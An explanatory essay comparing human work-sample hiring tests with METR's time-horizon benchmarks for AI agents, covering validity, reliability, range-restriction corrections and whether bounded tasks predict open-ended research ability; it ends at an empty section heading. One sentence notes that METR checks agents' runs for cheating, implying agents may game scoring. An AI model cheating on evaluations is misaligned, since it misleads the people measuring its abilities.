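# What an eight-hour task reveals about research ability in humans and AI agents

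## What work-sample tests and task-length benchmarks measure

A work-sample test is a hiring test in which a candidate does part of the actual job under standard conditions and an assessor scores the result. Psychologists have studied these tests for more than half a century, mostly to find out whether people who score well go on to do the job well. A task-length benchmark is a similar, more recent test for AI agents, which are AI models with tools (such as a command line) that can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. It consists of tasks ordered by how long skilled people need to complete them. Readers of either score usually want to know how well the candidate or agent would do work outside the test. That work is much like the test for a mechanic or a typist, but it may be quite different for a researcher, because much of research is deciding what the task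 should be.

### A mechanic and an agent

In 1972, J. E. Campion devised four tasks for hiring maintenance mechanics at a food-processing company: install pulleys and belts, take apart and repair a gearbox, install and align a motor, and press a bushing (a metal sleeve) into a sprocket and ream it to fit a shaft. Smith (1991) reports in *Work Samples as Measures of Performance* that when Campion tried the tasks with mechanics, those who did well also tended to get better ratings from their supervisors for use of tools, accuracy and overall mechanical ability. The same mechanics took several paper-and-pencil tests, including one of mechanical comprehension, but none of these tests showed a statistically significant relation to the ratings.

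*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, includes an example of a task that takes a skilled person eight hours. An AI agent must make a Python program that checks trades against past market data run about thirty times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor, and everything the program did before must still work. The agent receives written instructions and some starter resources, such as code, data and documentation. When it has finished, a piece of code called a scoring function returns a number between 0 and 1.

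The two set-ups are similar, but people play different parts in them. The company is testing the applicant, whereas METR is testing the agent and pays skilled people, called baseliners, to attempt most of its tasks so that it can compare the agent's performance with their times. According to *Work Samples and Simulations*, a guide from the US government's Office of Personnel Management, trained assessors may watch how an applicant behaves as well as measure what the applicant produces. METR checks agents' runs for cheating but otherwise scores only the final output. So a mechanic who aligned the motor by a lucky guess might lose marks for it, but an agent would not be marked down for guessing correctly.

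### Predictors, criteria and correlations

Psychologists call the test score the predictor, and the criterion is the later performance they want to predict. In Campion's study, the predictor was the workshop score and the criterion was the supervisors' ratings. The validity coefficient, *r*, is the correlation between the two across a group of candidates. It ranges from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that the ratings rise with the scores along a straight line, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship.

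Five invented mechanics are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Mechanic | Test score | Supervisor's rating a year later |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 3 |
| B | 60 | 2 |
| C | 70 | 1 |
| D | 80 | 5 |
| E | 90 | 4 |

The average score is 70 and the average rating is 3. Multiplying each mechanic's distance from the average score by their distance from the average rating, then adding the products, gives 0 + 10 + 0 + 20 + 20 = 50. The squared distances add up to 1,000 for the scores and 10 for the ratings, and the square root of 1,000 × 10 is 100. So *r* = 50/100 = 0.5, which is roughly what older reviews found for work-sample tests.

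A correlation of 0.5 is useful but quite loose. An employer who hired the two top scorers here would get the two best workers, but one who had to choose among A, B and C would rank them in exactly the reverse order. The correlation also doesn't measure whether anyone is good enough, because adding a point to every rating would leave *r* at 0.5.

A test that looks like the job may not have a high validity coefficient. Smith describes a 1971 study by Inskeep of three tests for sewing-machine operators, built to reflect real shirt-making operations: aligning pieces of cloth in clips, threading needles, and sewing along a pattern on a slowed-down production machine. The score on each was the time taken, so a good test would have shown a clearly negative correlation with earnings, which depended on output. The three correlations were −0.02, −0.06 and −0.08. Smith suggests that piece-rate earnings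 may have been a poor criterion. Either way, resemblance to the job is a reason to expect validity, but researchers still have to collect criterion data and check.

Reliability is a different property. It is the extent to which a measurement would repeat itself with other tasks, occasions or raters. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks its measurements, describes how an agent running GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks and failed on every attempt at another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the rest. Repeating one task would therefore mostly reproduce the first result, whereas a different task of the same length could easily reverse it. Even many attempts at a single eight-hour task are weak evidence of how an agent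 would do on eight-hour tasks in general.

People can mistake reliability for validity, a warning Smith passes on from Robertson and Kandola. Their 1982 review of 60 work-sample tests found a median correlation of 0.75 between decision-making tests and performance in an assessment centre, which is itself a set of job-like exercises. That correlation is very high, but it relates one test to another and doesn't show how well either predicts performance in the job. The same caution applies when two automatically scored AI benchmarks show the same trend.

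In the time-horizon paper, Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human completion time accounts for roughly 80% of the variation between tasks in how often AI models succeed. This supports using human time as a measure of difficulty. The correlation is not a validity coefficient, because it compares tasks rather than candidates and because both quantities come from inside the benchmark. There is no outside measure of how well the agent does the real work, comparable to a supervisor's rating.

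### What a time horizon is

An AI agent's time horizon is the human task length at which evaluators predict the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. An agent with a 50% time horizon of eight hours should succeed about half the time on benchmark tasks that take skilled people eight hours.

The hours in a time horizon are the time a human needs for a task, and they express how hard the task is. Many readers take them to be the length of time an agent can work on its own, a reading that METR's page explicitly rejects. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish an eight-hour task in a few hours. Another agent might run for three days on a ten-minute task and fail, which would not raise its time horizon. In a note for METR (2026) on the measure's limitations, one of the paper's main authors describes time horizon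 as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

METR measures a task's length by the serial work it requires. It does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

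The phrase "eight-hour task" also covers two slightly different measurements. For most of METR's longer tasks, the length is the time that successful baseliners took to reach a target, or an estimate where METR had no usable baseline. For the seven machine-learning tasks of RE-Bench, a benchmark that METR added to its suite, baseliners had a fixed eight hours to score as high as they could. An agent passes one of these tasks if it gets at least the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours on it. In both cases, the human is someone new to the project. METR likens this person to a freelancer or a recent hire, and warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do what an experienced professional does in eight hours at their own job.

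### The parts of research that a task designer does in advance

These tasks are all bounded, meaning that someone else has fixed the goal, resources, time limit and scoring in advance. In open-ended research, the researcher must also decide what to pursue, what counts as success and when to stop. Kwa and colleagues call the RE-Bench tasks "open-ended", but they are bounded in the sense used here because only the method is open, while the goal and scoring are fixed.

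One task comes about as close to research as a bounded task can. The candidate must work out the best trade-off between a language model's size and the number of training steps for a given computing budget, using only trial runs that each take less than a fiftieth of that budget. The score combines how well a model with the submitted settings predicts text and how accurately the candidate forecast that result. The task takes experimental skill because the candidate has to choose which small runs to do, get them working, and extrapolate from noisy results without fooling themselves.

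But by the time the candidate sits down, somebody has already decided that the question was worth asking, that predicting text was the right measure, and that a day was long enough. METR had people complete each task in its suite at least once to confirm that it was possible, so a candidate who is stuck at hour six can be confident that a solution exists. It is therefore nearly always sensible for the candidate to carry on while time remains. Researchers seldom have that assurance, so part of their skill is knowing when to quit.

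The table splits research into seven activities and marks what the designer of a bounded task usually supplies.

| Activity | Does the task designer supply it? | What remains for the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Yes | Understanding the instructions |
| Planning | Partly: the score settles what would count as an answer | Choosing a method and an order of work |
| Building | Partly: starter code, data and a working environment | Most of the work |
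| Running | Partly: the machine and the time limit | Carrying out and monitoring the experiments |
| Interpreting | Partly: the scoring code delivers the final verdict | Reading intermediate results along the way |
| Deciding whether to go on | Partly: the aim is feasible and the deadline fixed | Dropping one method for another |
| Reporting | Mostly unnecessary | Submitting a file or a number |

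*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems for research, divides research differently, into eight stages that run from idea generation through literature review and experiments to peer review and publicity. Most of these stages produce something that can be inspected, such as a figure or a manuscript. The decision whether to continue has no stage of its own and appears only in the feedback loops, as when a reviewer's objection sends the researcher back to do more experiments. It deserves a separate row because it leaves so little evidence, as papers seldom mention the projects that their authors were right to abandon.

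The top row of the table is hard to test for a related reason. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), another survey, observes that new ideas are usually checked by judging their novelty, and ranks this as the weakest kind of check and the one least tied to whether an idea turns out to be valid. Benchmark designers can score faster code in seconds, but they have no comparable way to score the quality of a question.

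Some trials fall between bounded tasks and open-ended research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and a budget of thousands of dollars, and asked the paper's authors to grade the result. The agents had to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle the question and recognise when an approach had failed. They did not have to find the question, because human researchers had already picked one good enough to sustain months of their own work.

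### From a score to research ability

Basing a claim about research on a benchmark score requires two inferences, and the evidence for one is much better than the evidence for the other.

One use of a benchmark score is to infer ability on similar tasks. This requires that the benchmark's tasks be a fair sample of their kind and that human time track difficulty for AI reasonably well. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested the second assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes but climbs fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time elsewhere. Difficulty therefore increases much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in human time. For tasks longer than 30 minutes, human time seems to be a reasonable measure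 of difficulty. The inference should still be limited to closely similar tasks, because METR's note reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to operate a computer by sight than for software tasks.

The other inference is from bounded tasks to open-ended research. Employers make a similar inference when they hire a scientist based on a day's exercise, and for people it has some intuitive support, since those who are good at one are often good at the other. For AI the link could be weaker. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check success. Any task that a benchmark can score automatically is also one that a developer could train on, so scores might rise quickly while progress on the top row of the table is slower. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows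 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports *MIT Technology Review*'s view that the central question is how far this kind of progress carries over to work where success is harder to measure. METR has begun to examine this question. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks to the older suite.

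An eight-hour score may still be useful evidence of research ability, because much of what people call research is bounded work once somebody has set it up. An agent that did all of that work well could speed up a laboratory considerably without ever choosing a question. Kirgis and colleagues, whose own trial left them sceptical about agents' research ability, say they do not know how far AI development depends on open-ended research and how far on improving well-specified metrics. An eight-hour score is more informative if well-specified work makes up a larger share.

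## Why a sample of work might predict the rest of the job

A day's exercise covers only a small part of most jobs, so an employer who relies on one is assuming that candidates who do well on it will also do well at the rest of the job. For a researcher, the rest includes choosing the question and deciding when to give up on it. Whether the assumption is sound depends on why test scores predict job performance, and psychologists have offered several explanations.

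### Signs and samples

In 1968, Wernimont and Campbell distinguished two ways of using a test. An employer can treat the result as a sign of an underlying trait, such as intelligence, that should also affect how the person does the job, or as a sample of the behaviour the job requires. They thought psychologists relied too much on signs. As Smith explains, they started from the idea that past performance is the best predictor of future performance. An employer should therefore search an applicant's work history for examples of what the job requires, and use a work sample or simulation if there are none.

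Asher and Sciarrino suggested in 1974 that a test predicts job performance better when its elements correspond point to point with those of the job. The ideal test would then be a miniature replica of the work, and a test of a single ability would usually do worse. A 1976 study by Gordon and Kleinman is consistent with this. Three classes of police recruits took a work-sample test covering firearms, defence tactics and police rules. Their scores predicted training performance in all three classes, while a general intelligence test predicted it in only one. But police training presumably covers the same subjects as the test, so these are close to the most favourable conditions for the theory.

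Asher and Sciarrino mentioned other possible explanations for the success of work samples. A replica lets people use their abilities together, which an employer would miss by adding up scores from separate tests. It may bring out the working habits that people use on the job. Or it may pick out people with more experience of the task, but not necessarily more aptitude. An employer hiring for exactly that task might not mind which explanation is right. It matters much more when most of the job is different, because experience of aligning motors is little help in planning a maintenance schedule.

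A small calculation shows how much is at stake. Suppose that a test perfectly measures one part of a job, that this part counts for a fifth of overall performance, and that candidates vary equally in their skill at the tested part and at the rest. Let ρ be the correlation, across candidates, between those two skills. The correlation between the test and the whole job is then

(0.2 + 0.8ρ) / √(0.68 + 0.32ρ).

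This comes to 0.24 if ρ is 0 and 0.65 if ρ is 0.5. Someone who thinks a test is predictive only because it resembles the job should expect something like the lower figure. The higher figure is possible only if the score is also a sign of something that helps with the untested work. So for a job that is mostly unlike the test, even a defender of samples has to rely on signs.

Siegel and Bergman's 1975 study of US Navy recruits suggests that a narrow sample of work can become less predictive over time. The recruits had failed the written tests for machinist's mate school. Siegel and Bergman taught them pieces of the job, such as cutting gaskets and finding faults, in sessions of 15 to 30 minutes, then scored what they had learned. Nine months later, these scores predicted performance on three of seven measures, including knowledge of tools and equipment. At eighteen months they predicted none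 of the seven, while the written tests predicted six. Siegel and Bergman thought that the specific training scores helped to predict early success, but that continued success depended on more general verbal and conceptual abilities.

This evidence is thin, because only 34 of the original 99 recruits were available at eighteen months and, as Smith reports, critics found several faults in the analysis. But a larger study by Siegel in 1983 also found better predictions at nine months than at eighteen.

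### Why one task is a small sample

A task that closely resembles the job may still be a poor sample of it, because people's rank order changes from one task to the next. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) measured this effect in schoolchildren and Marine Corps riflemen. The children did practical investigations, such as finding out which paper towel absorbs the most water or whether sow bugs (a kind of woodlouse) prefer damp places to dry ones. The riflemen did 35 tasks from their own job, including setting up a helicopter landing zone and measuring distances on a map.

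Some people did better than others overall, and some tasks were harder for everyone. But the largest part of the variation in scores came from particular people doing unusually well or badly at particular tasks, which statisticians call the person-by-task interaction. One child might do well with the paper towels and badly with the sow bugs, while another might do the reverse. The choice of rater made almost no difference.

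| Assessment | Share of variation from person-by-task interaction | Reliability of a single task | Tasks needed for a reliability of about 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science, California researchers | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| School mathematics | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| School science, California state programme | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine Corps riflemen | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

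The Spearman-Brown formula shows why more tasks help. If a single task has reliability *r*, the average score over *k* comparable tasks has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

A person's general skill contributes to every task, while their luck with particular tasks tends to cancel out over several. If a single task has a reliability of 0.30, which is near the top of the range in the table, three tasks have a combined reliability of 0.90/1.60, or about 0.56, and seven have 2.10/2.80, or 0.75. Ten tasks are needed to exceed 0.80.

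Ten 15-minute tasks, each about as long as those in the state programme, fit into a morning. Ten eight-hour tasks would take an applicant two working weeks. An employer with one day therefore has to choose between one realistic task and many short ones. The choice may be less stark than it seems, because a day-long task contains many separate steps and some of the luck may average out within it. But Shavelson and colleagues found that performance varied even among near-identical problems, such as working out which electrical components were inside each of six sealed boxes. They also rejected making tasks more alike to improve reliability, because the set might then represent the subject less well.

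Low reliability limits validity. In standard test theory, a score cannot correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its reliability, which for a single task at 0.30 is about 0.55. In the earlier example, replacing the perfect test with one such task would reduce the correlation of 0.65 to 0.36, and the correlation of 0.24 to 0.13. Using seven tasks would raise them to about 0.57 and 0.21. Extra tasks of the same kind are therefore useful, but they help an employer little if the untested skills are unrelated to the tested ones.

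The tasks may not explain all of this variation, because researchers usually give each task only once and so cannot tell a child who is bad at the task from one who was having a bad day. Cronbach, Linn, Brennan and Haertel raised this problem in 1997, and *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a 1999 follow-up to the earlier work, addresses it. The 1993 data already contained a hint of it. When 26 children did two of the investigations in both May and October, 59% of the variation came from changes in which children did well at which task between the two dates, and only 32% from differences between tasks that held on both dates.

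This makes little difference to an employer, because one score from one day is unreliable either way. For AI agents, evaluators can separate the two sources by running the same agent on the same task many times. METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly and got the same result every time on most tasks, which suggests that the choice of tasks is the bigger problem for agents.

The format of a test also matters. Shavelson and colleagues gave 186 children the electrical and sow-bug investigations in four forms: a practical scored by an observer, a practical scored from the child's notebook, a computer simulation and a set of short-answer questions. Observer and notebook scores agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.71 on the two investigations, but the average correlation between any two of the four formats was only 0.42. This supports Wernimont and Campbell's preference for samples, since asking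 people about a piece of work seems to be a poor substitute for having them do it.

### What people can do and what they usually do

Even a large and varied set of tasks would show only how people work when they know someone is scoring them. In 1960, the psychologist Lee Cronbach separated tests of maximum performance, which assess what people can do at their best, from tests of typical performance, which assess what they do day to day. A 1988 study of supermarket cashiers by Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied this distinction to performance on the job. A cashier might scan goods very quickly while a manager times them, but more slowly on an ordinary afternoon.

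One account holds that people perform close to their maximum when they know they are being evaluated, accept an instruction to try hard, and work for a short enough time to stay focused. Under these conditions nearly everyone makes an effort, so differences in scores mostly reflect ability. On ordinary days, people also differ in whether they work on the task at all, how hard they work and how long they keep it up. A short test requires little persistence, so it cannot show who has it. Consistent with this account, a 1993 follow-up study of cashiers found that general mental ability predicted maximum speed slightly better than it predicted typical speed.

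Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested the theory more directly. They had 138 students look up prices on two computer retailers' websites for an hour and a half, alone in a room with games and the rest of the internet available. After about 45 minutes, an experimenter came in and watched for five minutes. The students spent 70% of their time on the task before the visit, 82% during it and 59% afterwards. Their speed rose from 0.65 correct prices a minute to 0.87, then fell to 0.70. Scores on a test of relevant knowledge correlated 0.50 with speed during the visit, but only 0.33 with speed before it and 0.25 with speed afterwards.

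Speed under observation correlated 0.65 with speed beforehand and 0.49 with speed afterwards. Five minutes is a short time to measure anyone, so noise weakened both correlations. Correcting for the reliability of each measure raises them to roughly 0.90 and 0.72. Observed performance therefore predicted unobserved performance well in this experiment, though less well once people had grown tired of the task. These figures exclude eight other students who left early because they found the task too strenuous or too boring, so the experiment may understate how much persistence matters.

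An hour and a half is also much shorter than a job. Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, used a more natural setting, the first term of an MBA course, where students rated one another's teamwork. Ability predicted both typical and maximum performance, while motivation predicted only typical performance. They measured maximum performance over five days, so by that standard an eight-hour test is much closer to a measure of maximum performance than of typical performance.

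The meta-analysis *The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance* (2012) found a correlation of 0.42 between the two. This may be an underestimate. Sackett complained in 2007 that few studies had compared the two fairly, using the same kind of measure at the same time, and mismatched measures would tend to lower the correlation.

These results depend on human boredom and on how people respond to an observer, so they give no estimate of the gap for AI agents. But a short test gives any candidate little chance to show persistence, and an agent that works well for eight hours might still handle a month of failed experiments badly.

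### From people to AI agents

A validity coefficient is specific to the population in which researchers measured it, and all the coefficients so far come from people. Someone who does well on one mental test usually does better than average on others, and a single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores, according to Krakauer's review, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). That is a reason to expect ρ to be well above zero for human candidates. An employer can benefit from this pattern without knowing its cause, but anyone who wants to use an agent's benchmark score in the same way needs to check that agents show the pattern too.

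There are good reasons to doubt that a sample of work predicts the rest of the job. Asher and Sciarrino worried that a work sample might reward experience rather than aptitude, and developers can give a model far more practice at one kind of task than any applicant could have. Specialised systems show the most extreme gaps between skills. AlphaGo, for example, was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. General-purpose agents are uneven in subtler ways. METR reports much shorter time horizons for tasks that require an agent to operate a computer by sight. Krakauer found almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding benchmark and a hard test of general knowledge, though that estimate may rest on very few models.

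AI benchmark scores correlate strongly overall. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. This agreement is the rationale for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale of general capability.

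Other analyses use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from 2025, the first component captured about half the variation, roughly as much as the general factor does in people, and its main weights were all positive. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* found a general factor accounting for about 66% of the variation across 591 models. Krakauer's own figure was 90%, for 19 models on five benchmarks.

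These results seem to suggest that a score on one kind of task is at least as good a sign of other abilities in AI models as it is in people, but much of the correlation may come from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, but it wouldn't help anyone pick the better reader of two ten-year-olds. Similarly, later AI models are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI notes that its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* adds that current models do differ on time horizons and on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, even though both correlate highly with other benchmarks over the longer period.

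A fairer comparison is between models of about the same age, as an employer compares applicants for the same post. Krakauer grouped models by period and analysed their scores on four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months, and 64% among four from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering. This share would be expected to fall if models were becoming more specialised, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a trend. With so few, the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

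Epoch AI found some sign of specialisation too. After the general component, the next largest component had high weights on office work and computer use, and negative weights on understanding video and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". The component was only borderline significant, but it matched what people generally took to be Anthropic's priorities at the time, which suggests that developers can improve some abilities more than others.

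The same analysis describes two possible reasons for the general component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers spend money improving each one. Benchmark data would look much the same in both worlds. But in the deep world, a high score on an eight-hour coding task would be evidence that the agent can also choose good research questions. In the contingent world, it would be evidence of this only if developers had also worked on that ability.

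The correlations between benchmarks cannot settle which world we are in, or what ρ is for research, because every benchmark in these analyses consists of bounded tasks. They show how well one kind of scorable work predicts another. As a better test, Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual that models have not met in training, and checking whether it still correlates with general capability. Skill at choosing research questions would be a good candidate if someone could score it and the models compared were released at about the same time.

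## How well work samples predict job performance in hiring studies

Many psychologists have correlated human workers' work-sample scores with their performance in the whole job, and others have averaged the results across studies in meta-analyses. The most widely cited average correlation used to be 0.54. The best current estimate is 0.33, and nearly all the evidence for it comes from people who already had the job.

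### From 0.54 to 0.33

The higher figure comes from a 1984 meta-analysis by Hunter and Hunter, who compared work-sample scores with supervisors' ratings. Schmidt and Hunter repeated it in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998), a summary of 85 years of hiring research. Work samples ranked first among the 19 methods it covered, slightly ahead of tests of general mental ability (also called cognitive ability) at 0.51.

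Other reviews gave lower numbers. Schmitt and colleagues reported an average of 0.32 in 1984, from seven studies with about 380 people in total, and Russell and Dean reported 0.37 in 1994. These are raw correlations, whereas Hunter and Hunter's 0.54 is corrected upward for noise in the ratings, so the gap is smaller than it looks. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.60, which is fairly typical, 0.54 would correspond to a raw correlation of about 0.42. The remaining gap is hard to explain because Hunter and Hunter left no record of the studies they used.

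*A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth, Bobko and McFarland, 2005) re-examined the older literature and found serious problems in an influential 1974 review by Asher and Sciarrino, who proposed the point-to-point theory. The review had counted written tests of job knowledge as work samples, along with situational judgment tests, which ask people what they would do in a described situation. Many of its correlations came from studies that kept only the top and bottom thirds of the people tested. In other studies, the person who judged job performance had seen the test scores or given the test.

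Leaving out the middle third of scorers makes the sample more varied than the full group, which inflates the correlation. If scores are normally distributed, a true correlation of 0.33 would appear as about 0.39. Letting the same person see both the test score and the job rating can inflate the correlation much more, since a supervisor who knows that a mechanic did well on the test may give a higher rating for that reason alone. Roth and colleagues found six correlations with this flaw, which averaged 0.69.

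Without the flawed data, the average raw correlation was 0.26, or 0.33 after correction for noise in the measures of job performance. The corrected average was 0.40 for studies published up to 1982 and 0.31 for later ones, so even the older studies fall well short of 0.54. Hunter and Hunter may have relied on some of the same flawed data, but this can't be confirmed without a list of their studies.

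### Correcting for noisy ratings

Two supervisors who rate the same employee often disagree. An employer wants to predict how well the person works, and one supervisor's impression is only a rough measure of that. The noise lowers the correlation between the test and the ratings, so psychologists divide the raw correlation by the square root of the criterion's reliability:

*r*₍corrected₎ = *r* / √*r*ᵧᵧ

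Here *r*ᵧᵧ is the reliability of the criterion. A reliability of about 0.62 takes Roth and colleagues' 0.26 to 0.33.

The estimated validity depends on which reliability figure is used to correct it, because lower reliability produces a larger correction. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, recommend using the agreement between different raters, and cite averages of 0.61 for non-managerial jobs and 0.46 for managerial ones. Consistency between the items on one supervisor's form is a poor substitute, because a supervisor with a high opinion of someone tends to give high marks for everything. For assessment centres, which mostly test managers, replacing a reliability of 0.60 with 0.46 raised the estimated validity from 0.29 to 0.33, with no new data on the centres themselves.

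Objective measures are noisy too. In the 1988 study of supermarket cashiers, scanning speed measured over one week had a reliability of only 0.80, though a four-week composite reached 0.95.

Psychologists don't usually make the same correction for noise in the test, because an employer has to decide using the actual score. The 0.33 figure therefore already reflects the effect of luck in which tasks a candidate got.

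### Correcting for range restriction

A second correction, for range restriction, deals with people who are missing from the data. Suppose a firm tests a hundred applicants and hires the ten with the highest scores. Only those ten will have performance ratings, and their test scores will be close together. The correlation between test scores and ratings among the ten could be small even if the test did an excellent job of keeping out bad workers.

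When the firm hired on the test score alone, the standard correction, known as Thorndike's Case II, is

*r*₍corrected₎ = *Ur* / √(1 + (*U*² − 1)*r*²)

where *U* is the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by that of the employees' scores. If the applicants' scores are 1.5 times as spread out, a correlation of 0.33 becomes 0.46. If they are only 1.1 times as spread out, it becomes 0.36. A researcher who needs both corrections should make the one for noisy ratings first, because the estimate of reliability usually comes from employees and so has a restricted range as well.

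Employers almost never hire on a single test, so range restriction is usually indirect. The people in a study might have been hired through an interview that favoured some of the same people as the test. Thorndike's Case III corrects for this if the researcher knows how the interview, the test and later performance correlate with one another. A newer formula, Case IV, needs only the ratio of the standard deviations of test scores among hires and applicants, but this still requires data on applicants.

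Neither 0.54 nor 0.33 includes a correction for range restriction, because the studies didn't provide the necessary information. The long argument over when to make this correction therefore doesn't explain why the estimate for work samples fell. It still matters for comparing work samples with other hiring methods and for deciding whether 0.33 is too low.

### When to correct

In 2022, Paul Sackett and three colleagues argued that psychologists had been correcting for range restriction far too much. Meta-analysts had taken *U*, which measures how much hiring narrowed the spread of scores, from predictive studies, in which researchers typically test applicants and later measure the performance of those hired. They applied it to all the other studies because normally only predictive studies show this narrowing. But about 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses were concurrent, meaning that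 researchers tested current employees, who got their jobs by some other route. Range restriction in such studies is usually small.

The reason is that hiring on one measure does little to narrow the spread of another unless the two are closely related. Let *c* be the correlation, among applicants, between the new test and whatever the employer used for hiring. If hiring reduces the variance of the old measure to a fraction *v* of what it was, the variance of the new test's scores falls to

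1 − *c*²(1 − *v*)

of what it was. For normally distributed scores, *v* is 0.36 if the employer hires the top half of applicants and 0.17 if it hires the top tenth. The table shows the resulting values of *U*.

| Correlation between the test and the basis for hiring | *U* if half are hired | *U* if one in ten is hired |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| 0.7 | 1.21 | 1.30 |
| 1.0 (the test itself decided) | 1.66 | 2.43 |

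Sackett and colleagues say that different kinds of hiring test rarely correlate above 0.5, so most concurrent studies should resemble the top row. A correction suited to the bottom row would greatly exaggerate validity. When they had no good basis for estimating *U*, they made no correction, reasoning that it is better to underestimate a test than to overestimate it.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023) disputed this in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, describing conditions under which concurrent studies do have substantial range restriction. One plausible case is a firm that buys a new ability test to replace a similar one from another company, then tries it out on employees it hired with the old test. Sackett's group replied in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that they favour correcting whenever researchers have the information to do so.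 They objected to guessing, since published studies often don't say how the employees were originally hired. They also thought the conditions Oh and colleagues described were too uncommon to have much effect on an average.

Ones and Viswesvaran raised a more basic objection in 2023, arguing that ability tests have similar raw validities in predictive and concurrent studies, which suggests that range restriction is similar in both. Some of their evidence came from the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a set of tests that the US employment service studied across hundreds of jobs. Sackett, Berry and colleagues, in *A reply to commentaries* (2023), point out that employers in those studies had not used the GATB to hire anyone. We therefore can't infer from the similarity between the two designs what happens when a test does decide who gets hired. The 1984 review by Schmitt and colleagues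 separated these cases. Ability tests had an average validity of 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where employers had ignored the scores, and 0.26 where they had used them. Sackett's group would expect this order, although the differences are modest and the studies may have differed in other ways.

The two sides also disagree about how much restriction the GATB studies contain. In 1983, Hunter pooled workers from many jobs to estimate how varied applicants would be, and concluded that applicants' scores were about 50% more spread out than those of workers in a single job. By the formula above, even if employers hired just one applicant in ten, they would produce that much restriction only if the test correlated at over 0.8 with the basis for hiring. Sackett and colleagues repeated Hunter's analysis on a newer set of GATB studies with about 38,000 people. After adjusting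 for the fact that applicants for one job are less varied than workers in general, they found a difference of only 6%. A 2019 re-analysis of the older studies by Salgado and Moscoso implies about 16% after the same adjustment. Hunter's large correction looks hard to defend, but these figures also suggest that validity estimates are slightly too low without any correction.

The argument continued in 2025, when Bobko, Roth and colleagues published *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*. They objected to ranking hiring methods when only some of the estimates are corrected for range restriction. A method could rank higher because it is better, because its studies had less range restriction, or because its estimate was corrected. This warning seems right for close rankings. Sackett's group replied the same year, in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered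 estimation*, that "conservative estimation" was their name for one narrow principle and that most of the complaints were about other choices.

Le, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Range Restriction Corrections in Personnel Selection*, worked on the formulas instead. Case V, one of the most accurate, requires a figure for how much hiring narrowed the spread of job performance. This figure is hard to obtain because people who were never hired have no performance ratings. Le and colleagues estimate it with another formula, Case IV, and then use the estimate in Case V. They tested this approach on simulated data.

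For work samples, correcting for range restriction probably makes only a small difference. The Case II formula is only a rough guide when restriction is indirect, but it raises the correlation from 0.33 to 0.36 if *U* is 1.12, and to 0.41 if *U* is 1.30. Returning to 0.54 would require a *U* of about 1.8, which is higher than even Hunter's estimate for ability tests.

### How work samples compare with other methods

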